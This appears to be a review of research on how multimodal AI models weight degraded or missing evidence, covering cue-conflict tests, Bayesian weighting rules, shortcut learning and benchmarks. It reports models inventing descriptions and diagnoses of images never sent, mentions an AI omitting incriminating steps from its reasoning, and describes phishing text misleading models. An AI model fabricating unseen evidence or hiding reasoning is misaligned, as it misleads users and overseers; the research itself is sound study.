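# Which cues a model falls back on when its primary evidence is degraded

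## Primary evidence, fallback cues and how reliance is measured

Many AI models draw on several sources of information to produce one answer. A vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, might receive a chest X-ray and a typed question about it. If the X-ray fails to upload, the model receives only the question. A radiologist would ask for the missing image, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often describe an image that nobody sent and then give a diagnosis. The answer then comes from the wording of the question and from what the model learned in training about the X-rays that usually accompany such questions.

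A cue is any feature of the input, or any learned expectation, that a model can use to reach its answer. A shadow on the lung is a cue, and so is the question "where is the fracture?", which presupposes that there is one. A channel, often called a "modality" in research papers, is a route by which evidence arrives, such as image, text, sound, a sensor or a written reasoning trace. The primary evidence is the channel or cue that should decide the answer in a given task, here the X-ray. Degradation is any loss of usable evidence, and a fallback cue is one whose influence on the answer grows when the primary evidence degrades. In the X-ray case, the fallback cue is a language prior, which is the answer the model would favour based only on the question's wording and its training.

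### Corrupted, absent and controlled evidence

Corrupted evidence is still present but degraded, often to varying degrees. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) blurs images at five strengths and, separately, replaces a growing share of the words in a passage with random ones. The problem is how much weight the model should still give to a partly legible image.

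Corruption can also be invisible. If a clinic's software attaches another patient's X-ray, the image is sharp and of the right kind, but useless. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or did not match the question. The trained models no longer gave unsupported answers to blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved genuine images from the right domain that did not belong to the question.

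Evidence is absent when the model receives none of it. This can happen because social network users decline to share their location or patients refuse a risky or invasive examination, as Ma, Ren and colleagues note in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (2022). Missing evidence is easy to detect in principle, but learning how to respond to it is harder, because ordinary training data pair each question with its evidence and so contain no example of the right response.

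Evidence is under adversarial control when someone with an interest in the result decides what evidence the model receives. A job applicant can leave a bad reference out of the file, and an AI system can leave an incriminating step out of its written reasoning. The gap may look exactly like an accidental one, but people seldom withhold evidence that helps them, so the gap is itself evidence about the answer. Test results from accidental losses are a poor guide to deliberate withholding, because accidents affect favourable and unfavourable cases alike, while an adversary removes evidence where doing so changes the outcome.

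### Removing a channel

Reliance on a cue is how much an answer changes when someone alters or removes that cue. The most direct way to measure it is to remove an input channel from a trained model and compare the scores. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026), Sui, Tan and colleagues did this with models that classify image-text pairs, in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. Removing the images lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 4.74 points, and by about 20 points in the worst combination.

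Part of that loss reflects how the two-channel model had learned to depend on the image, not just the information the images carried. Sui and colleagues also trained models on text alone, and in 26 of the 27 combinations these beat the two-channel model when it also had only text.

Removal also produces an input unlike anything in training, because experimenters cannot truly delete part of a picture and instead replace it with black patches, zeros or a special placeholder. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly reports a tumour on a brain scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when areas unrelated to the tumour are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. Over many scans the errors tend towards the same class, an effect known as missingness bias. A removal test on this classifier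 would wrongly treat the hidden areas as important. Adjusting only the model's output scores reduced the bias, so much of it may be fairly superficial.

One way round the placeholder is to fill the channel with real content from elsewhere. Al Nazi, Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, collected 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or thunder, that people could recognise about equally well from video, sound or text. The balance matters because in natural recordings one channel often simply carries more information than another. They then replaced one channel at a time with material about a different subject and computed:

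reliance on a channel = (accuracy with all channels intact − accuracy with that channel replaced) ÷ accuracy with all channels intact

Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, replacing the video by 6.1, and replacing the sound hardly at all. These figures combine the effect of losing evidence for the right answer with the effect of adding evidence for a wrong one.

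### Setting cues in conflict

A cue-conflict test deliberately uses that second effect. The model receives two cues that support different answers, and its answer shows which one it followed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture. Standard image classifiers label it an elephant, so they follow texture over shape.

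For numerical answers, the test yields a weight. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Xie and Alanwar asked models for the position of a marker on a ruled line. Suppose the marker is at 0.40 in the image, but a sentence places it between 0.45 and 0.55, a range whose midpoint is 0.50. An answer of 0.47 is three tenths of the way from that midpoint to the image's value, so the image has a weight of 0.3.

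A test that puts cues in conflict needs a control to check whether the model can use the neglected cue on its own. In *Words Speak Louder?* (2026), Wang, Xiao and colleagues assembled 620 video clips in which the words point to the wrong emotion, as when a speaker says sarcastically "there's no place I would rather be than here". The models had to judge whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. None of the off-the-shelf models got more than 32.7% right, where chance is 50%. This could have happened without the words overriding the face, since the models might have been unable to read faces. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested three vision-language models on the muted video without a transcript. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points, so the models could read many of the faces but followed the words anyway.

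High scores can mislead too. All 620 clips have misleading words, so a program could reverse a text-only model's answers and get 94.4% right without any video. The same method gets 0.7% right on a companion set of 280 clips in which the words are right and the face misleads. A model has to do well on both sets before its score counts as evidence that it uses the face. A conflict between two intact cues also doesn't show which one the model would rely on if one of them were degraded. To find that out, experimenters have to repeat the test at several levels of degradation.

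### Testing on partial input

Partial-input tests examine the data directly and the model only indirectly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, which is to keep only one chosen part of the input in every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on that part, and test it. If the new model does well, the task can be solved without the evidence that should decide the answer. The paper's main example is SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 70.1%, compared with 88.3% for one given both and about a third for guessing.

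A dataset can contain a shortcut even if a model given only part of the input scores poorly. Feng and colleagues planted a code word in each sentence of a pair, so that A in the first with B in the second always meant "follows" and A with F always meant "contradicts". Neither word identifies the label by itself, so a model that sees only one sentence can only guess, while a model that sees both can score perfectly from the code words alone.

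A rule based on a cue can score well even if a particular model doesn't use that cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied language models that judge failed runs by AI agents, reading each log and naming the faulty step. In one set of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error, so the rule "pick the last step with reasoning" was right 99.7% of the time. The three off-the-shelf judges tested did not follow this rule. They scored between 56% and 59%, and when Xu and Gao added a filler sentence to every step after the error, only 1 of the judges' 536 correct answers moved to the new last step with reasoning.

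By contrast, judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when task-related reasoning filled the later steps. Yet at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new endpoint, and the rest of the wrong answers were elsewhere after the error. A model can therefore depend on a cue without following it when it moves, and a test that counted only the answers that moved with the cue would have largely missed the dependence.

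### How training sets reliance

The fine-tuned judges are a case of shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under changed conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended cue. A pneumonia detector also learned a shortcut. It could recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

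Training favours such rules because they are easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. They compare this to blocking in animals, where an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them would still answer "cow" when fog hides the animal, because it already relied on the grass when the animal was visible.

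Modality competition is a similar process between whole channels. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved that when a network trains on two channels together, only some of its encoders, the parts that process one channel each, learn adequate features, although a network trained on either channel alone would learn that channel's features well. In their proof, the network learns adequate features for the channel that happens to correlate better with its random starting weights. The result covers a simplified case with one-layer encoders, artificial data and channels that are combined only near the output.

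In a vision-language model the contest starts unevenly, because the language part has already had extensive training. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the text pathway begins near its optimum and leaves the vision pathway little error signal to learn from. They also calculate how much a model loses by ignoring the image altogether. Write Q for the question, V for the image, A for the answer and H for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The gap in training loss between the best model that uses the image and the best one that ignores it is:

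I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question alone makes "yes" 90% likely and the image always settles the answer, ignoring the image adds an average of 0.47 bits to the loss per question, compared with one bit if the wording gave no hint. The more the wording predicts the answer, the smaller the difference in training loss between a model that uses the image and one that ignores it. The formula does not determine which of the two training will produce; predicting that requires the argument about the head start. Xie and Alanwar give the same explanation for a robot policy that never learned to use a visual tag painted on every training image.

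### Four responses to lost evidence

A model that reweights shifts its answer gradually towards the remaining cues, much as the human brain weights each sense by its current reliability. A model that switches bases its answer on one other cue alone. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, for example, robot policies given an unreadable instruction carried out one default task. An average can hide which response occurred, since a mean image weight of 0.3 may come from a model that compromises on every trial or from one that copies the text on seven trials in ten and reads the image on the other three. Among the six vision-language models Xie and Alanwar tested on the ruled line, between 39% and 78% of answers matched the sentence's midpoint exactly.

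A model can also fill in the missing evidence, as in the X-ray case. In Ahmed and colleagues' account, standard training never corrects an answer given without an image, so the model may in effect average over the images that its training makes likely for the question. Its answer would then be close to the one it would give for the most likely image, which often shows disease because medical images tend to enter collections when they show something noteworthy. The resulting answer looks like any other. Filling in also differs from open guessing, since Asadi and colleagues found that scores fell when they told a model that it had no image and should guess.

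Abstention means declining to answer or asking for the missing evidence. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to abstain by showing each question with its proper image and with three invalid ones, for which the correct response was to decline. The trained models also refused to answer on some valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of the same model. In tests by Al Nazi and colleagues, models often abstained when one of three channels was intact, although human annotators judged that one was nearly always enough to answer from. When all three channels were replaced, abstention was right in about 98% of cases, but the models abstained far too rarely.

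## A blurred image against a scrambled text

Psychologists have studied conflicts between the senses since the 1960s, and their results provide a benchmark for models that receive an image and a text. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an early experiment in which Rock and Victor had people grasp an object while looking at it through a distorting lens. People judged its size mainly by sight. When Heller later blurred the view with stained glass, people relied more on touch, which indicates that vision had dominated in the earlier experiment because people could see well.

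### Weighting each sense by its reliability

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, put this on a mathematical footing. People combined what they saw with what they felt much as an ideal observer would, and touch took over as the visual noise increased. An ideal observer is a calculation that makes the best possible use of the available evidence. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the formula for judging an object's size:

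combined estimate = w_V × S_V + w_H × S_H

w_V = (1/σ_V²) ÷ (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²), and w_H = 1 − w_V

S_V is the size estimate from vision and S_H is the one from touch. Each σ² is the variance of one sense's estimates, or how widely they scatter over repeated judgements. The formula gives the least variable estimate possible if each sense is right on average and the two senses' errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

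Suppose vision puts a block at 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch puts it at 54 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Vision gets a weight of 0.8 and touch gets 0.2, so the combined estimate is 50.8 mm. If blur raises the visual standard deviation to 4 mm, the observer still follows the same rule, but the two weights swap and the estimate moves to 53.2 mm.

Combining the senses also gives a more precise estimate than using only the better one. According to *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, the variance of the combined estimate is the product of the two variances divided by their sum, which is always less than either variance. In the blurred example it is 3.2, compared with 4 for touch alone. Ernst (2006) also points out that when two senses measure the same property, one can stand in if the other is missing or degraded.

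### An additive rule for two competing answers

The size formula needs a quantity with values in between. If a photograph shows a blue sky and a caption calls it grey, no answer lies halfway. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, derived a rule for this kind of choice. Write q for the question, t for the text passage, v for the image, a_T for the answer that the text supports and a_V for the answer that the image supports. The model's preference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers:

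s = log [P(a_T | t, v, q) ÷ P(a_V | t, v, q)]

A positive s favours the text's answer, a negative s favours the image's, and zero means the model is evenly split. Bayes' rule separates s into what the evidence contributes and what the model believed beforehand. If the passage and the image also count as independent evidence once the answer is fixed, the evidence splits into two terms:

s = e_T + e_V + π0

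Here e_T is the logarithm of the ratio of the passage's probability if a_T is the answer to its probability if a_V is. e_V is the same quantity for the image, and is usually negative because the image supports a_V. The last term, π0, is a language prior, the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to estimate e_T and e_V, which cannot be measured directly. A model that sees the passage without the image should have a preference of e_T + π0. Barua and colleagues therefore scored the two answers with the question alone, with the passage added and with the image added, then subtracted to get e_T and e_V.

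Their final step allows for bias:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π0

A weight β of 1 means that a source shifts the preference as much when the other source is present as it does alone. Unlike the w's in the size formula, which change with the noise, the β's represent a fixed tendency to overweight or underweight a source. In the additive rule, degradation changes the evidence instead, so scrambling a passage pushes e_T towards zero and blurring an image does the same to e_V.

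An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Let β_T = 0.6, β_V = 1, e_T = 3, e_V = −1.5 and π0 = 0. Then s = 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, which gives the text's answer a probability of 57%. The text's answer is more likely even though the model gives the image more weight, because the passage provides twice as much evidence. If blur halves e_V to −0.75, s rises to 1.05 and the probability to 74%. If scrambling halves e_T instead, s falls to −0.6 and the probability to 35%.

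### Predicting the effect of two degradations at once

To test the rule, Barua and colleagues assembled 2,765 conflicts from three sets of questions about images: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. In one conflict, a scanned invoice shows the number 100001 while the passage gives 52479. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered each question under all 36 combinations of six blur levels and six word-replacement levels.

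The researchers fitted β_T and β_V for each model and dataset on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded. They then used these weights to predict preferences on new questions in the other 25 conditions, in which both sources were degraded. Because they measured the single-source evidence again at each level of degradation, they were testing whether fixed weights and simple addition can turn separate measurements into a joint preference, not how much evidence a given blur destroys.

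The predictions accounted for 69% of the variation in preferences (R²) for Gemma3-4B and 80% to 86% for the other three models. Results were similar for larger models from three of the four families, at 76% to 87%.

| Model | R² on the 25 new conditions | β_T ÷ β_V across datasets | Text evidence ÷ image evidence, both sources clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
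| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.9 to 3.1 |

Several other rules could also explain why blur pushes the model towards the text and scrambling pushes it towards the image. One is to follow only the source that gives the more confident answer, but its R² was lower by 0.22 to 0.35. Adding the evidence with both weights fixed at 1 also lowered R², by 0.14 to 0.32, so the biases are needed. Among more elaborate rules, letting the two sources interact raised R² by only 0.001 at most, and freeing the prior's weight and adding a constant raised it by at most 0.017. When its weight was freed, the prior in Qwen3.5-4B counted for only 0.53 to 0.66 of what it should under Bayes' rule.

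The weights also carried over to different kinds of damage. In a second grid, Barua and colleagues blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and replaced the scrambled passages with fluent ones that gave progressively weaker support. For example, the first passage put the name "Rossignol" clearly on a pair of skis, the next described the name as faint, the third mentioned only partial lettering, and the last mentioned no brand. Weights from the first grid predicted preferences in the second almost as well as weights fitted to the second grid itself, with R² differing by at most 0.021. This is the best reason to treat β as a property of the model and the type of question, since a weight that described only the effects of blur would not be expected to predict preferences when pixels are blacked out.

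As an image is blurred, a model falls back on the text more quickly when the answer depends on fine detail. On scanned documents, where the answer is in fine print, a two-pixel blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's. On photographs, the same model shifted gradually.

The preference s is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to two given answers, which is not quite the same as what it would write. When the models reasoned before picking an option, their choices matched the sign of s in 75% to 82% of the cases where swapping the option letters did not change the choice. Agreement was higher when s was far from zero.

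### Is faith in text blind?

The additive rule is relevant to an earlier, much-cited claim by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text". They took questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages, and had GPT-4o write a correct and an incorrect passage for most of them. Ten models were then given the image and one passage, warned that the text might contain errors, and asked to answer the questions.

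Their main measure, the text preference ratio, covers only questions on which a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. It is the share of cases in which the model, given both, follows the text, excluding cases where it follows neither. With incorrect passages about photographs, the ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 83% for Claude Haiku, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, while Claude Sonnet's did not fall. The strength of the effect therefore varied widely even among these models, most of which date from 2024.

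A high ratio does not show that a model overvalues text. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for passages that would be enough to answer the question without the image, so a model could read the answer instead of working it out from the image. Barua and colleagues reused many of these passages and found that, for every model on every dataset, the clean text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the clean image. Under those conditions, a model that weighted text and images equally would usually follow the text. Qwen3.5-4B gives text only about two thirds of the weight it gives images, but it still leaned towards the text on the real-world scenes, where the text's advantage in evidence was largest.

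Deng and colleagues had found a sign of this when they sorted questions by how certain a model was when given only the image or only the text. Models tended to follow whichever source gave the more certain answer. When both were uncertain, models often gave an answer that matched neither.

Part of the original claim still holds. The ratio covers mostly questions the model gets wrong from the image when the passages are correct, and mostly questions it gets right when they are incorrect. A model that is reasonably good at detecting when it has misread an image should therefore follow the text more often when the passages are correct. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed it about equally often, with ratios of 86.3% for correct passages and 85.5% for incorrect ones, although larger versions did better. Putting the text before the image also made Phi-3.5 follow the text more, which differences in evidence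 strength alone do not explain, since the evidence was the same.

Deng and colleagues attribute the bias to training data. They derive a bound on a model's error for questions with images, and one term in it grows with the proportion of text-only training examples. That proportion is high because vision-language models start from language models. The bound allows for a text bias but does not show that text-only training data causes it. However, fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples that mixed correct, incorrect and irrelevant passages with ordinary questions raised its accuracy with incorrect passages from 29% to 71%. Its accuracy with correct passages fell from 92% to 88%, because it also relied less on correct text. Telling the model to focus on the image, without fine-tuning, raised its accuracy with incorrect passages only to 34%.

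Whether a model follows text out of bias or because it is strong evidence matters little to an attacker who controls that text. In one task, models named the brand on a web page from a screenshot and the page's code, which a phisher can fill with a false brand name. False names cut Molmo-7B-D's accuracy from 87% to 41% but barely changed that of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Even a model that weights both sources fairly can fail, because the attacker can make the false text as explicit as they like.

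### Arithmetic and charts give opposite results

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found in *Which Source Wins?* that the same model responds differently on different tasks, although one might expect it to respond the same way if β stays fixed. They tested six open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on two kinds of conflict. For arithmetic, they showed a picture of one word problem next to the typed text of a different one, so they could tell from the answer which problem the model had solved. For charts, they paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different figure for the same question. They then degraded one source at a time. At the heaviest level, they either blurred the image, added noise and reduced its contrast, or deleted or replaced about 35% of the characters in the text.

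Their measure, which resembles s, is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, each averaged over the answer's tokens. On arithmetic, five of the six models shifted more when the text became hard to read than when the image did. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the larger set of problems, the median shift was 1.98 for degraded text and 0.02 for degraded images. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which showed little difference on one set of problems and shifted more for degraded images on the other. On charts, all six models shifted more when the image became hard to read. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's shifts were 1.51 for degraded text and 2.75 for degraded charts.

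All six models still moved further from the image when a picture of a plain table replaced the chart, so the chart's bars and axes were not responsible. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that models have no fixed preference for text or vision, and that which one they rely on depends on the task and the form of the evidence.

The additive rule could produce this reversal without any change in the weights. Under the rule, the shift caused by degrading a source equals its β times the evidence lost. If the heaviest degradation destroys all the evidence in a source, the preference shifts by β_T·e_T when the text goes and by β_V·|e_V| when the image goes. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

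β_T·e_T − β_V·|e_V| = s − π0

The right-hand side is the model's preference when both sources are clean, minus its prior. So losing the source it prefers when both the text and the image are legible should move the model further than losing the other. The reversal then requires only that text provides the stronger weighted evidence on arithmetic and images provide it on charts.

The models' written answers fit this pattern. Qwen2-VL-2B's rate of following the report rose by 93 percentage points when the chart became unreadable, so it must have followed the chart on at least 93% of those items at the start. InternVL2-8B, which Ghosh and colleagues could test only on written answers, was the only model that responded more to a degraded report than to a degraded chart. Its answers shifted by 68 percentage points when the report became unreadable, so it had mostly followed the report at first.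 OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna followed the typed text on 60% to 66% of clean arithmetic conflicts, and its answers changed more when the text was degraded. On charts, it rarely followed the report until the chart was badly damaged, and its answers changed more when the chart was degraded.

But written answers are weak support for the rule, because a model can only shift away from a source it was following. A model that follows the chart 95% of the time has more room to shift away from the chart than from the report, as almost any account would predict. The graded scores avoid this ceiling, but testing the rule on them would require each model's preference with the question alone and with each source alone, at every level of degradation. Ghosh and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly from each source alone. To check whether the chart had simply lost more information, they divided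 each shift by the proportional loss of that accuracy, and the reversal remained.

That check does not rule out a difference in evidence, because two equally accurate sources can differ in how strong their evidence is. If one source makes the right answer three times as likely as its rival and another makes it a thousand times as likely, both lead to the right answer. Degrading them may remove all the accuracy of both, but the second then loses far more evidence.

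Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both studies. Barua and colleagues found almost equal weights for it on all three of their datasets, with β_T ÷ β_V between 0.97 and 1.03. If those weights hold for arithmetic and charts, differences in evidence must explain the model's results there. That is plausible for the larger arithmetic set, where the picture and the typed text are both ordinary word problems and the model showed almost no asymmetry. On charts, the image would have to supply more evidence than the report, the reverse of what Barua and colleagues found on every dataset. The reports may be harder to use than the short passages in those datasets, since a report lists the relevant figure among figures for other years or categories.

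The arithmetic test fits the rule poorly because the rule assumes that both sources bear on one question, whereas here the model receives two different problems and has to decide which to solve. Its choice may depend on how it interprets its task. When the prompt presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an asymmetry towards text of 0.81 on the larger arithmetic set. The asymmetry fell to 0.06 when the prompt called the two Source A and Source B, although their contents were the same. Fixed weights can account for the direction of the reversal, but a full explanation would also need to cover how the instructions assign roles to the sources.

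### Blending within an answer or switching between answers

Xie and Alanwar had models estimate a marker's position on a ruled line, which can show whether a model compromised between the image and the sentence, unlike an answer of "blue" or "grey". They made the image less reliable by widening the marker into a blob and adding pixel noise, and the sentence less reliable by widening its stated range, with six levels of each. They estimated each model's errors from 200 trials per level with one source alone, then used those errors to calculate the ideal weight for the image in all 36 combinations.

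Plotting a model's actual image weights against the ideal ones gives a slope. A slope of 1 means that the model's weight rises as quickly as it should when the image becomes relatively more reliable, and a slope of 0 means that the weight doesn't change with reliability. The six models' slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, so they all adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

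The size of the shortfall depends partly on how one reads the sentence. The slopes above assume that "between 0.45 and 0.55" excludes every position outside the range and gives no information about positions inside it, so an ideal observer should use the image to choose within the range. If the sentence instead means a bell curve centred on 0.50, as in the formula for sight and touch, the slopes run from 0.23 to 0.99, and two of the Qwen models come close to the ideal. The instructions also mattered, since InternVL3.5-8B's slope rose from 0.35 to 0.52 without the request to combine both sources.

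When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, the marker's position became much harder to read, and five models gave the image too little weight, between 0 and 0.07 when the ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image too much weight, 0.70, when the image was sharp and a sentence stated the marker's exact position.

These weights are averages over answers, many of which copied the midpoint of the stated range. Much of the apparent adjustment may therefore come from copying the text less often as the image improves. This seems to contradict the additive rule, which easily beat a rule that follows a single source.

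The two findings concern different stages, however. Barua and colleagues measured the scores a model gives two answers before it chooses one. Those scores can blend evidence from both sources even though the final answer must be one or the other. In the invented example, a model that samples its answers with a preference of 0.3 would choose the text 57% of the time and the image 43%, which looks like switching from trial to trial. Something similar may happen on the ruler. A language model writes a number as a string of tokens, so if the text supports "0.50" and the image supports "0.40", "0.46" won't necessarily score well, even though it lies between them. The switching rule that Barua and colleagues rejected was also rigid, since it required the more confident source always to win and the other to have no effect on the scores.

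Comparing errors would help to distinguish averaging from copying. When both sources agree, a model that averages them well should make smaller errors than it does with the better source alone, as people do with sight and touch. A model that copied one source at random on each trial could not do this. The difference matters to anyone checking the output, because an averaged answer moves away from the text when the image disagrees with it, while an answer copied from the text matches it exactly whatever the image shows.

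### A typical colour against a fading one

In the conflicts so far, the fallback cue was another source in the model's input, but it can also be something the model learned in training. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to produce purple bananas and green stop signs, then removed the colour from the whole picture in steps. They drew a box around each item and asked for its colour, either naming the item (e.g. "banana") or just calling it an "object". The picture is the same in both cases, so any difference in the answers comes from naming the item.

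With full colour, the six models usually followed the image, reporting the false colour on 64% to 79% of pictures. Naming the object in the question lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. For things with no typical colour, such as cars and umbrellas, naming the object had no effect or slightly raised the probability of the colour shown, so a more specific question does not by itself explain the drop for bananas.

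As the colour faded, the drop stayed about the same size, between 2 and 9 points. The models also became less likely to report the shown colour under either wording, so the drop made up a larger share of what remained. In five of the six models, that share grew from 6–12% at full colour to 10–36% at the fourth level.

The additive rule predicts this direction, since π0 stays the same while e_V shrinks towards zero. The exact amounts are harder to predict. Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate the answers by combining each model's typical colour for an object with its reading of the picture. For objects with no typical colour, where the prior should not matter, the calculation was still wrong by up to 32 percentage points, and they replaced it with the direct comparison between the two questions.

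## Questions about an image that was never supplied

If a photograph is missing altogether, a model has only the question and its language prior. Researchers encountered this prior soon after 2015, when visual question answering, the task of answering typed questions about pictures, gained its first large dataset. Early models often answered from the question's opening words, for example saying "tennis" when asked which sport a picture showed. VQA v2, a rebalanced dataset from 2017, countered this by pairing each question with two similar pictures that called for different answers. VQA-CP, from 2018, gave each type of question a different mix of answers in training and in testing, so a model that had memorised the usual answer did badly.

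Both datasets measure whether a model answers correctly when it has a picture, but not whether it can detect that the picture is missing. That ability matters more now that models write fluent descriptions instead of single words.

### Descriptions of nonexistent images

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays and licence plates, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts didn't mention that the images were missing. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes a nonexistent image without expressing any doubt, and the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input, such as an object that someone has erased from a photograph.

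The models described the missing images in specific detail. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures expected in that tissue. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. The question's wording determined the kind of picture the models described, but the details differed between models.

The 60% figure depends on an automated judge, GPT-5, which counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues used a smaller model as the same kind of judge and compared its labels with human labels on 420 responses. It caught 96% of the responses that people labeled as mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of the ones it flagged. Their test also included mismatched images, and a judge that sees only the response can mistake an honest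 description of the wrong image for a mirage. That error can't occur when there is no image, so the overcount in the 200-question test is probably smaller.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The common diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. These frequencies don't indicate how often a clinic would see such errors, because they come from one model and every prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis. Mirages can also err towards health, as when GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a nonexistent chest X-ray, which could falsely reassure a seriously ill patient.

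### Instructions that demand an answer

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how often a model reports that an image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate, even in the companies' chat applications, where models otherwise detected a missing image more often than through the API. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect with blank and mismatched images. An instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%.

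Developers have tried to train models not to answer as if they had seen a missing image. In GPT-5's system card, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI said it had removed images and other important content from requests during training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. When OpenAI then tested models on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed, its earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

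The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives results for two later models on the same type of test:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's increase to a conflict between following the format and abstaining, since a model allowed to output only an integer cannot report that the chart is missing. But GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. All these models date from 2025, and the reversal within four months suggests that each release should be tested separately.

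### How much of a test score survives

A mirage can still contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore also measured how well models do on standard image benchmarks without the images, and defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Across six benchmarks, the four models tested (two versions of Gemini Pro, plus GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

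On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 (43.8%) right without the images. It got 61.5% right with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two accuracies, is 0.71. Each question has five options, so random choice would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers the ratio to (43.8 − 20) ÷ (61.5 − 20), or about 0.57.

The correction matters more when questions have fewer answer options. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images would have a mirage score of 0.67 even if it guessed at random without them.

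The paper's counts allow the same calculation for three models on three benchmarks. MedXpertQA has five-option medical questions, and MMMU-Pro has four-option college-level questions in 30 subjects.

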